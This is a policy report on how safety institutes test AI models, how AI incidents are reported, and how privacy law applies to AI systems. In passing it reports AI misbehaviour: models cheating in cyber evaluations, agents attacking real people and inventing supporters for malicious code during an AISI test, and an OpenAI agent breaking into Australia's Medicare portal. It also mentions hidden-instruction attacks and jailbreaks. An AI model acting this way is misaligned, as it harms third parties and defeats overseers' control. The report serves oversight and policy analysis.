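AISI uses two kinds of cyber test, according to its comparison of open-weight models. Narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty each test a specific skill, while simulated networks require a model to carry out an attack from start to finish. The Kimi K3 test used both. Its narrow tasks came from ExploitBench, a public set of 41 flaws in V8 that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University assembled. The simulated network, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which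 would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

Only specialists can build such tasks, and the tasks go out of date. Public questions end up in training data, so a high score may only show that the model remembers the answers. NAAIMES recommends keeping some questions or answers private for this reason. It also warns against tests that every leading model now passes, because they no longer distinguish between models.

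Making a test realistic is harder. Nobody defends the network in The Last Ones, a model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a route through the network. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own once someone gave it access. They did not extend this finding to networks that staff monitor around the clock, such as a bank's.

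Tasks that involve agents also need a sandbox, a closed computing environment that keeps an agent's actions away from real systems. Sandboxes can also leak information to the agent. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and found that, despite countermeasures, it could name the institute and identify one of its operators. An agent that can discover it is working for a safety institute may behave better than it would for anyone else.

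### Getting the model's best effort

A low-effort test can miss what a model is able to do and make it look safe. Testers therefore adjust their instructions, the model's tools and its reasoning effort to get its best performance, a process they call elicitation. Too much tuning can overstate the model's ability, because the instructions may end up fitted to the particular test questions. NAAIMES advises splitting the questions into three groups: two to five questions for exploring, 70 to 80 percent of the total for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. Nobody should look at the final group until the tuning is over.

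The amount of computing power used in a test affects the result. UK AISI and CAISI allowed Kimi K3 up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, for each attempt on The Last Ones. AISI has found that raising such limits changes both the measured ability of agents and how fast the best models seem to be improving. An institute with a small computing budget may therefore report that a model can't do something that a criminal with more money could get it to do. AISI has released a tool that saves some of the cost by stopping a test early only where the estimate is already precise.

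Testers also have to review what the model did during the test. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to a July 2026 entry in its list of publications. A cheating model might look up the answer online or find a solution file left in the test environment, and its score would overstate its ability. NAAIMES recommends switching off internet access unless the task needs it, keeping complete logs, and using a second model to search them for cheating. The logs may also show the model remarking that it is in a test, but a model that makes no such remark may still have noticed.

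### Scoring, and an agent test in nine languages

ExploitBench was easy to score because an exploit either works or fails. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. It scored 0 out of 41, while the strongest models averaged 20. It did better on the simulated network, reaching step 17 of 32 on average. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier, averaged 11. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable models had finished it in six or seven.

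Scoring is much harder when success is a matter of judgement. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI agents by institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. AISI announced the exercise in July 2025. Britain led a strand on cybersecurity, and Singapore led one in nine languages on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

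In the Singapore strand, testers gave two models, labelled only A and B, the same 156 tasks in each language. Some requests were plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send private data elsewhere, or a batch of tweets to post that included a password. The agents worked with simulated tools, so no real money or data moved. Two other models and human reviewers then judged each agent's actions.

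| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Larger, weights not public | Smaller, weights public |
| Pass rate across languages | About 33 to 57% | About 14 to 35% |
| Average pass rate | About 46% | About 23% |

These are poor results. In the network's previous exercise, which tested conversation, pass rates for the best combinations reached about 99 percent. (The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) reports that Singapore, Japan and Britain had also led an earlier multilingual test.) But an agent could fail the agent test without doing harm, by refusing an innocent task or being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out around 30 percent of the innocent tasks. The pass rates therefore count both dangerous and clumsy agents as failures, and a minister could not tell from the headline figure which problem was larger.

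The human reviewers disagreed with one judge model on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and with the other on 23 to 41 percent. The judge models were usually too lenient. For example, they classed as innocent a request for an agent to move money out of stolen accounts. Disagreement was highest in Kiswahili and two Indian languages, Telugu and Hindi, although India took no part in the exercise. A country that relies on an automated judge built mainly for English may get its least reliable scores in the languages its people speak.

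Translation also caused errors. The teams translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools, mostly by having native speakers check machine translations. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool, the mismatch could make the agent fail even if it acted correctly. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation. Writing new tasks avoids some translation errors and can cover local crimes that a foreign test set would miss.

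### What 300 clean attempts prove

Seah and colleagues ran each combination of model and language once and caution against reading much into small gaps. A difference of two percentage points is about three of the 156 tasks. At a pass rate of 40 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about eight points in either direction, before allowing for faulty translations or inconsistent reviewers.

The arithmetic is less intuitive when a test finds no failures at all. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get a model to reveal a patient's address, and it never does. The failure rate could be zero, but it could also be small enough for the testers to have been lucky. If the true rate is p, the chance of one clean attempt is 1 − p, and the chance of 300 in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper 95 percent limit is the value of p at which so clean a result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

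(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.00994, or about 1 percent.

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the 95 percent upper limit on the true rate p at about 3/n after n clean attempts. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. After 300 clean attempts, the limit is about 1 percent. A true rate of half a percent would still produce 300 clean attempts about 22 percent of the time, so the testers cannot rule it out.

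A hospital chatbot with a 1% leak rate could still be consistent with this test, yet it would leak about 100 addresses a day if it handled 10,000 such requests daily. Testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a leak to bring the upper limit on the leak rate down to 1 in 10,000.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If testers reached 300 by asking each of 30 questions ten times, and the model nearly always answered a repeated question the same way, they would have the equivalent of little more than 30 independent attempts, and the limit would be close to 10 percent.

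More seriously, the limit applies only to attempts like those in the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues more generally that results from a set of tasks support statistical predictions only about other tasks from the same set. Testing a model on three hundred polite questions in English gives no limit on the failure rate for questions in Hindi, for an agent connected to the hospital's email, or for next month's version of the model. It is an even worse guide to the failure rate against attackers, who keep searching for a question that works rather than picking questions at random. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests) even against the best-defended systems.

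Kimi K3 scored zero out of 41 on ExploitBench, but by the rule of three its true success rate could still be as high as about 7 percent. That limit applies only to flaws like those in the test, which all come from one piece of software. Kimi K3's one complete attack on the simulated network is stronger evidence because it proves that the model can carry one out. Ten attempts are too few to show how often it would succeed, and the 95 percent range for its true success rate runs from below 1 percent to about 44 percent.

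### Reporting the result

The developer needs enough detail about a finding to repeat the failure and fix it, while the public needs the test design, the score and its uncertainty, but not working instructions for an attack. The Kimi K3 assessment gives margins of error, explains how the simulated network differs from a real one, and discloses that the model's overall cyber score comes from a single set of tasks.

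Tests before release usually produce less public detail. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI's findings feed into daily work with AI companies, national security bodies and other governments. The public gets summaries such as AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. Such figures are good evidence of a trend, but they don't help a hospital choose between two products.

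| Step | What testers need | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the harm | Subject experts and a written definition of success | Nobody can connect the score to a real danger |
| Get access | An agreement with the developer, and enough days to use it | Filters or usage limits hide what the model can do |
| Build the tasks | Specialists, native speakers and some unpublished questions | The model has seen the answers, or a translation error looks like a safety failure |
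| Run them | Computing power, a sandbox and live monitoring | The test understates ability, or an agent acts outside it |
| Score them | Human reviewers to check automated judges | Lenient judges pass unsafe behaviour |
| State the uncertainty | Enough independent attempts | Chance differences look real |
| Report | A secure channel to the developer and freedom to publish | Nobody fixes the fault |

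### When a test reaches real people

AISI had most of the resources in that table, but one of its tests still went badly wrong in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber exercise in which agents from seven models attacked simulated networks over 122 runs. AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters and given the agents internet access, to match what a human attacker would have. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for accepting it. The human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

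AISI's security staff noticed odd traffic on 28 July and within an hour had stopped every run and isolated the machines, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. They found it through general network monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked. Some instructions were faulty and led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. This doesn't fully explain the misbehaviour, since agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

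AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not revisited the decision quickly enough as models improved. This is the same error as applying the results of 300 clean attempts to a new model. Years of uneventful tests had shown how older agents behaved, but the new agents were more capable.

The incident also led AISI to pause its riskiest cyber evaluations. It did not report that it could resume most of its work until 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A smaller country might have no such agency to help it, and a pause of that length could leave it with no testing at all while new models came out.

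An institute therefore needs an incident plan before it runs its first agent. Staff must know who can stop a test at night, how to preserve the logs, and whom to warn outside the institute. AISI had to notify GitHub, which hosted the software project, and contact others the agents had affected. It also planned an outside review by METR, a sensible step for a public body investigating its own mistake. Some tests will still need internet access to be realistic, but AISI now requires its staff to justify it each time.

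### What the rules require, and whether a model can pass

Few governments require anyone to go through this procedure. Schwab and colleagues found six binding provisions on evaluation, but only four require someone to carry out an evaluation. Two of those four apply to the model's developer, one in the EU's AI Act and the other in South Korea's Framework Act. This is inconsistent with the study's summary, which states that only the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on developers. Either way, a developer in most of the twenty jurisdictions can legally release a model that no outsider has tested.

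Of the study's 136 provisions on evaluation, binding or not, ninety allow self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party; some allow both. Self-assessment is practical because developers know their models best and already have the necessary access, but it also lets a company choose its own tests and judge its own results. Rules that call for independent assessment often rely on older systems of supervision. The United Arab Emirates' central bank, for example, expects licensed financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year, and a data protection commissioner in Dubai accredits bodies that certify AI systems.

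Most of the provisions name a kind of test without setting a benchmark, a threshold or a condition for failure. A company could comply with many of them by running a test and filing the result, even if the model did badly. The case for agreed pass marks is that without them, developers and institutes would argue about every bad result after the company had already spent the money and announced a launch date.

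The institutes are not ready to set such marks for frontier models. NAAIMES left the interpretation of results out of its guide. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the British institute, AISI, offered to help develop practices that might later inform formal standards, and added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". AISI may be cautious partly because it depends on companies for access, but there are also good technical reasons. A score that rises with the computing budget cannot serve as a fixed limit unless everyone uses the same budget, and judge models that disagree with people on a quarter of cases cannot reliably enforce a 95 percent pass mark. Developers would also train their models to pass any test whose contents they knew.

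Pass marks are more realistic for a particular product in a particular job, because the buyer knows what the system is for and can define failure. A hospital can list the requests its chatbot will receive, draw a test sample from them, and refuse to buy a system that leaks even one record in 3,000 attempts. New South Wales already requires its agencies to ask whether an AI system can be shut down without resistance, a question with a usable yes-or-no answer. Japan's rules for government purchases of generative AI call for checks before release and after a major model update.

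For general-purpose models, governments could more plausibly agree on a capability level that triggers further requirements than on a pass mark. High capability isn't a failure in itself, since the skills used to break into a network also help people defend it. For example, a model that completed The Last Ones in most of its attempts might have to undergo independent safeguard tests before release. This would work for models that stay on their developers' servers, but much less well for open-weight models like Kimi K3, because anyone with the weights can try to train the safeguards out.

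## Watching AI systems in use and reporting incidents

After a company releases a model, people use it in ways that no tester anticipated, other firms connect it to their own software, and the developer keeps updating it. Governments mostly learn of failures at this stage from organisations that keep records for their own purposes, and few laws require those organisations to report what they find.

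### Who notices a failure

Developers' usage records have the widest coverage, because one company can see how its model behaves for thousands of customers. A company can also search its records for past incidents. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI searched the records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website weeks earlier. But such records rarely include what happened after the model wrote or did something, such as whether a patient took the wrong dose. A developer also has no records of an open-weight model that somebody else runs, and it decides for itself which problems to mention to a government.

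Deployers, the organisations that use AI in their own work, are better placed to connect an output to its result. A hospital, for example, may hold both the chatbot's advice and the patient's blood test from the next morning, but someone still has to read the logs. *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that CERT-In, India's cyber agency, said most companies targeted by AI models and agents did not know they had been breached. Outsiders may need a court order to see the logs. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a case in Buenos Aires in which a court ordered experts to examine a face-recognition system. The police could legally use it only to look for listed fugitives, but users had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list.

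Complaints can reveal harms that look normal in a log, such as a polite letter refusing a benefit to someone entitled to it. But people complain only if they know or suspect that something went wrong. *Open Veins*, a study by the auditing organisation Eticas, examined a Latin American system that scored 3.9 million children for risk. A family might complain if the system flagged their child unfairly, but the family of a child it overlooked would not know there was anything to complain about.

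Claims that AI incidents are rising usually rely on databases built from press reports. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and Schwab and colleagues note a sharper rise in the OECD's monitor. These figures mix the effects of more failures, more use of AI and more journalists looking for stories, and separating them requires data on how many people used AI and for what. The databases also miss incidents that the press doesn't report. For example, nobody could have added the Australian break-in of June 2026 until officials made it public in September.

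Sector regulators hear about failures from the companies they supervise and can ask for more detail. But a bank supervisor might log an outage without asking whether a language model caused it, and would have no reason to be told if the same model failed in a clinic. Unlike incident counts, surveys can show how common an experience is. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* included a survey in which about a third of British respondents had used AI for emotional support in the previous year. But surveys are slow and miss harm that respondents never noticed.

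### From a failure to a correction

Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives a nurse the wrong dose and a patient falls ill. Somebody first has to detect the error and connect it to the chatbot. Rules on AI often omit this step. Of the 127 prohibitions on AI that Schwab and colleagues recorded, 56 percent don't specify who would notice a breach.

The hospital then has to decide whether the event meets the trigger, the legal description of what it must report. A trigger may be a result, such as a serious injury, or an event, such as an intruder entering a network. A rule about injuries would cover the sick patient but not a near miss, such as a wrong dose that the nurse caught in time.

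A deadline also needs a starting point. India's existing cyber rules give organisations six hours to report an incident after they notice it or are told of it, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026). Six hours suits a network intrusion because other targets may need an urgent warning. But doctors in the hospital might need days to work out whether the chatbot, the nurse or an old prescription was at fault. A short first notice followed by a fuller report deals with both cases.

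The body that receives an incident report has to act on it. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) explains that India's CERT-In gives each cyber incident report a tracking number, analyses it and advises on containment and recovery. Organisations running certain critical systems must generally follow up with the root cause and the corrections they have made, and an outside auditor sometimes checks the repair.

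For an AI failure, investigators would also need the exact model version, the instructions it had received and the conversation. If the fault lies in the model, the hospital cannot repair it alone. The developer needs to know about the finding, and other hospitals using the same model need a warning.

### Reporting duties in twenty jurisdictions

To enforce a reporting duty, a government needs to specify who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due, and what happens to an organisation that fails to send it. Schwab and colleagues looked for all four elements in rules aimed at general-purpose AI. They found 27 provisions that require or recommend some kind of incident report. Of these, 19 state no consequence for failing to report, and only three have both a deadline and a consequence.

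Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. France and Germany rely on EU law. The other eight are Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Canada has no duty even though it already has an institute that could receive reports. A jurisdiction's activity in other areas of AI policy is a poor guide to its activity on incident reporting. Across the study's four areas, Australia has 45 AI provisions and Britain has 44, but each has only two on incident reporting.

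Two of the three provisions with both a deadline and a penalty come from the EU. Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, meaning those in sensitive uses such as hiring and medical devices. Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within ten if someone has died, and within two if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Providers that miss these deadlines can be fined. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps the deadlines but requires a defined class of providers to report directly to the European AI Office. The third provision, a Brazilian resolution, gives public bodies 72 hours to report harmful events involving generative AI in the courts, so the state both makes and receives the reports.

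Even EU law sets no fixed number of days for developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. They must report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", and can face fines if they do not. A regulator could reasonably argue that a delay of three months was undue, so Schwab and colleagues go too far when they argue that a duty with no stated period has no point at which anyone can breach it. But it would be much harder to argue that three days was undue, and companies would spend time on that dispute that they could have spent reporting. The EU's code of practice adds a staged schedule for developers that sign it.

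South Korea has a comprehensive AI law, the Framework Act, but it creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. The country's financial supervisor has issued guidance asking financial companies to report immediately if an AI incident may spread through the financial system. The guidance covers some near misses, which no binding rule in the twenty jurisdictions does, but it is voluntary and applies to only one sector. In mid-2026 the government was consulting on a notification for high-performance AI that may fill part of the gap.

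### India's mixed system

India has no comprehensive AI law, but Schwab and colleagues found five incident-reporting provisions there, the same number as in the EU. The Indian provisions come from different parts of government and vary widely in force.

India's AI guidelines propose a national AI incident database in which reporting carries no threat of penalty. An advisory committee on AI in finance likewise recommended a tolerant approach to companies that report in good faith. India is the only jurisdiction in the study where officials left out penalties on purpose. They reason that companies will disclose more if they have less to fear, and that a database of honest reports is more useful than a legal duty that companies evade. But this approach also gives a firm no reason to report an embarrassing failure. India has yet to build the database. Once it has run for a year or two, India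 could test the approach by comparing the database with hospital, court and press records.

CERT-In took a firmer tone on 4 November 2026, telling government and private organisations in new audit guidelines to report every AI-related security incident within six hours, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026). Organisations should also rate each AI system as low, moderate, high or critical risk, based on factors such as how independently it acts and how sensitive its data is. Those carrying out AI security audits must keep logs for 180 days and synchronise the clocks across all their AI components. Synchronised clocks let an investigator put an agent's actions in order when it has moved through several systems. Long log retention, however, can conflict with privacy rules on deletion.

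The word "must" in these guidelines probably has less legal force than it seems to. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) reported that the document cites no legal provision, start date or consequence for ignoring it. CERT-In's *Advisories* page lists the guidelines separately from the agency's binding directions under section 70B of the Information Technology Act. Those directions, issued in 2022, set the six-hour deadline and apply to a prescribed list of cybersecurity incidents.

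A company that suffers an attack of a type on the 2022 list therefore has six hours by law to report it, whether or not the attack involved AI. If its chatbot gives a customer harmful advice, that may not count as a security incident under either document. The guidelines could still influence companies that expect to deal with CERT-In again, much as banks follow guidance from their supervisor. The six hours start only when someone notices the attack, and according to CERT-In, most of the companies that AI attackers targeted had not noticed.

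The telecom regulator, TRAI, published a proposal on 30 October to apply the national AI guidelines to its sector. Comments closed on 27 November, according to IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026). Phone companies would have to report critical- and high-severity AI incidents, according to EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026), but Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* noted that TRAI had not yet specified the deadlines. The most useful rule may be that phone companies would be responsible for failures in AI they buy from vendors, as Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026) reported. This would give them a reason to demand incident notices in their contracts, which could help get information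 from foreign developers that TRAI does not license.

| Indian measure | What triggers a report | Deadline | Consequence of silence | Binding now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-In directions, 2022 | Listed cybersecurity incidents | Six hours | Penalties under the parent act | Yes |
| Online intermediary rules, 2026 | Material involving an offence that another statute already makes reportable | None | Loss of legal protection for users' content | Yes |
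| CERT-In AI audit guidelines, November 2026 | Any AI-related security incident | Six hours | None stated | No legal basis stated |
| TRAI draft, October 2026 | Critical- and high-severity AI incidents in telecoms | Not yet set | Not settled | No |
| National AI incident database | Not settled | None | None, by design | No |

Only two of the five measures are legally binding, and neither covers AI failures in general. One event could also require several reports. Chambers describes separate channels for reporting to CERT-In, the agency for critical infrastructure and the Data Protection Board. A hospital whose AI agent leaked records during a cyberattack might have to report to all three while its staff were still trying to stop the leak.

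### What breach notification already does

Privacy law has required incident reports for years. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that suffers a personal data breach generally has 72 hours after learning of it to tell a named authority, and can be fined for failing to do so. The authority already has staff who handle these reports. A country without an AI law could use this channel to get reports about some AI failures quickly.

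Privacy law bases the duty to report on what happened to personal data. A hospital has a data breach if its medical chatbot sends one patient's file to another, but not if the chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the right dose, which is much more harmful. Schwab and colleagues found this problem whenever governments used an older reporting channel for AI incidents: an AI failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment may trigger no report, however severe it is.

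Governments can adapt existing reporting requirements to cover AI incidents. Israel's anti-money laundering authority tells financial bodies to file a report when generative AI or deepfakes raise suspicion. The authority can also identify the AI cases later, which it could not do if companies filed them as ordinary fraud.

Data breach law also puts the duty to report on the organisation responsible for the data. This works reasonably well when that organisation detects the intrusion, but badly when the intruder is an AI system and its owner finds out first, as OpenAI did.

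### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that it accessed both public and non-public files.

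Emails and text messages that ministers tabled in parliament in November show how news of the incident reached the government. According to Information Age, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at its public address for reporting security flaws. Staff first noticed the message during a routine check the next afternoon. They began validating the flaw after the weekend and confirmed it on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email.

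Australian privacy law probably did not require a report. Under that law, an organisation must notify the regulator and the people affected when someone gains unauthorised access to personal information it holds and serious harm is likely. OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence of access to personal information or patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government believed the same at that stage, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). If the agent had read patient records, the duty to report would have fallen on Services Australia, which did not learn what had happened until September and so could not have reported it in August. Its first information about what the agent had read also came from OpenAI.

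Cyber incident rules also generally put the duty to report on the organisation under attack. Any duty on Services Australia to tell the government's cyber authorities could not sensibly have started before its staff opened the email on 11 September, and the agency might have argued that it started on the 15th. OpenAI was like a researcher who finds a flaw and reports it voluntarily, except that OpenAI's own software had exploited the flaw.

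There was no AI-specific channel for reporting the incident. Schwab and colleagues found that, as of 30 July 2026, no developer in their sample had a binding duty to report serious AI incidents outside the EU, including under Australia's two provisions. California's Senate Bill 53 applies to OpenAI at home, but it covers catastrophic risks and "critical safety incidents", and a break-in at a foreign statistics portal would be hard to fit into either. Even the EU's duty might not have applied, because the AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by severe results, such as death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and an agent reading some program files and settings may not qualify.

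OpenAI therefore seems to have had no legal duty under any of the three channels to tell Australia when it did, and possibly no duty to tell it at all. The breach was also close to a near miss, since a similar agent might, with worse luck, have reached patient records. This is a good argument for a reporting trigger based on what an AI system did, such as entering a computer system without permission, in addition to one based on the damage.

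The dates also show how much a deadline could have achieved.

| Delay | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | Live monitoring of agents |
| Internal record to the email | At least 29 days | A legal deadline for developers |
| Email to the AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office | 9 days | A reporting point with staff on duty |

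A rule requiring a report within six hours of OpenAI noticing the break-in would have removed about a third of the 92 days. More than half may have passed before the company knew, and no reporting deadline could have shortened that part. Logs mattered more there, because OpenAI might never have found the break-in if it had deleted its agents' records after 30 days. India's 180-day standard would have covered the whole period.

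On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One asks it to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents by agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). This creates no duty to report and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Legislation could follow in 2027, and the government has announced plans for an AI safety regulator. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* also has chapters on escalation and on sharing information between agencies. Changes in these two areas need no new statute, and they address the nine days the government lost after OpenAI notified it.

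### Whether safety institutes neglect systems already in use

Even with better reporting rules, someone would have to look for harms that nobody reports. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that AI safety institutes don't do this. They write that the institutes study frontier models and dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, but that their mandates don't include monitoring systems after deployment or measuring the effects on people whom AI systems score. They argue that the consequences are worse in the Global South because wealthier countries have other forms of scrutiny. They found fewer than twenty published independent evaluations of AI systems in use from the past ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and southern Asia combined. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

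Their child-welfare audit shows what such scrutiny can find. The model predicted whether a child would enter a programme that separates children from their families, which happened to about 3 in 1,000. Its developers reported a score of 0.94 out of 1 for how well it ranked children by risk, but at the level that triggered alerts it missed roughly one in four of the children who entered the programme. If it flagged the top 5 percent of 100,000 children, about 220 of the 5,000 flagged would later be separated from their families. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its developers had left that age group out of the training data. The audit's commissioners received the report in March 2020 and never published it.

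Incident reports would have missed most of this, because no single event had gone wrong. A frontier model test would have missed it too, because the system was a narrow statistical model. Its faults came from the choice of what to predict and from the records available.

The argument needs some qualification, given what the institutes now do. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 after its release. AISI's survey on emotional support measured how people use AI. Australia's institute took part in the review of the Medicare incident, according to Bot Mutiny. Canada's institute funds work on dialect bias and on fake content in courts, which are outside Galdon Clavell and Magaard's short list of frontier risks. It is also expected to track emerging risks under the strategy behind it.

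Most of these activities do not involve watching a particular system at work. A test of Kimi K3 in a simulated network does not show how a bank in Nairobi uses it, and a survey cannot establish whether a benefits office wrongly refuses one group more than another. The criticism is right on the narrower point that none of the institutes described here has a standing programme for auditing the systems that governments and companies use to make decisions about people. The critics have an interest in the matter, since Eticas sells audits and conducted several of those in the count, and Galdon Clavell is president of an auditors' association. That is a reason to check their total, but their account of the child-welfare system is specific enough to be credible despite those interests.

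The institutes should not necessarily take over this work. An expert in computer attacks is not the obvious person to audit a child-welfare score, and a ministry that runs such a system already has the records and the legal responsibility. An institute could more easily help find patterns across many organisations. If five hospitals in five provinces each report a strange answer from the same model, each report may look minor on its own. Schwab and colleagues found that no rule in their sample makes any body responsible for combining such reports. An institute that tests the model already knows how to reproduce the fault, but someone would have to send it the reports.

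## What privacy law already requires of AI systems, and where it stops

Suppose a bank lets people apply for loans through an AI assistant. The assistant runs on a general-purpose model that a foreign developer trained mostly on text from the web. It reads the application and the customer's account history, asks questions, and recommends a decision to a loan officer, who nearly always accepts it. In Canada, India and Australia, privacy law can apply to both the bank and the developer, with duties that range from the collection of training data to the deletion of the customer's file.

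### One loan application, step by step

An AI developer's training data contains people's names, opinions and illnesses. In most countries, gathering it counts as collecting personal data, so the developer needs a legal ground. Canada's federal statute for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), generally requires consent. British law also accepts "legitimate interests", which applies when an organisation has a genuine need for the data that the person's own interests do not outweigh. The difference matters because developers can write a justification of their interests but cannot ask hundreds of millions of people for consent.

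The bank has to respect the purposes for which it collected its customers' data. A customer who disclosed her salary to get a mortgage would expect the bank to consider it when she asks for a car loan. She would probably not expect the bank to train the assistant on ten years of her statements, and under Canadian or Indian law the bank would usually need her new consent for that. The bank must also tell applicants what it collects and why. To do that honestly, it has to find out whether the developer keeps customers' conversations to train its next model.

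If the assistant tells the loan officer that an applicant went bankrupt in 2019 when she never did, the accuracy duty applies, because a false statement about her is still information about her. India and Singapore impose this duty where an organisation is likely to use the data to make a decision about the person, as a lender does.

The bank also needs reasonable security. For an AI assistant, this includes guarding against attacks that an ordinary database does not face, such as a hidden instruction in an uploaded payslip that makes the assistant reveal another customer's file. Such a leak could require the bank to give notice of the breach.

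A privacy impact assessment is a written study of how a project could harm people's privacy and how the organisation will reduce the risk. It is the closest thing in privacy law to a safety test before launch. Britain requires one for high-risk uses of data. Its Information Commissioner's Office sent Snap a preliminary enforcement notice in October 2023 over the assessment for My AI, a chatbot popular with teenagers, and closed the case in 2024 after Snap redid the assessment. But companies write their own assessments, and can complete them without anyone testing the system by attacking it.

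Rules on automated decisions apply when the assistant's recommendation becomes a refusal. British law covers significant decisions with no "meaningful human involvement", so the bank could not avoid the rules by having an officer click "accept" on every recommendation. The applicant could ask for information about the decision, put her own case, contest the result and have a person review it.

After the refusal, she can ask to see her data and, in some countries, to have it deleted. The bank can retrieve her application and the assistant's notes, but if it trained the assistant on her statements, they are hard to remove from the model. Mondaq's *Operationalising India's Data Protection Regime* notes that India's rules require organisations to keep personal and traffic data for a year for certain purposes. This can delay deletion, but it would help anyone investigating a failure later.

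Canadian and Indian law both hold the bank responsible for data that a supplier processes on its behalf. This gives the bank a good reason to negotiate a strict contract, but it does not let the bank inspect the web pages on which the developer trained the model years earlier. Only a regulator with authority over the developer can do much about that training data.

### Six statutes compared

The table covers the general privacy statute for private companies in each country. Most of India's duties have not yet started.

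| | India | Canada | Australia | Japan | Singapore | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 | PIPEDA, 2000 | Privacy Act 1988 | Act on the Protection of Personal Information, 2003 | Personal Data Protection Act 2012 | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 |
| Usual ground for using data | Consent or a listed "legitimate use" | Consent, with exceptions | Reasonable need; consent for sensitive data | A stated purpose; consent for sensitive data | Consent, with broad exceptions | Any of several grounds, including legitimate interests |
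| Data on the open web | Exempt if the person published it or a law required publication | Consent needed outside a short list of sources | Covered | Covered; consent mainly for sensitive data | No consent needed if publicly available | Covered |
| Use for a new purpose | Usually new consent | Usually new consent | Consent, or a related use the person would expect | Consent | New consent or an exception | Must be compatible with the old purpose or have its own basis |
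| Accuracy | Where data will inform a decision or go to another organisation | As far as the purpose requires | Reasonable steps | Duty to try | Where data will inform a decision or go to another organisation | Accurate and, where necessary, up to date |
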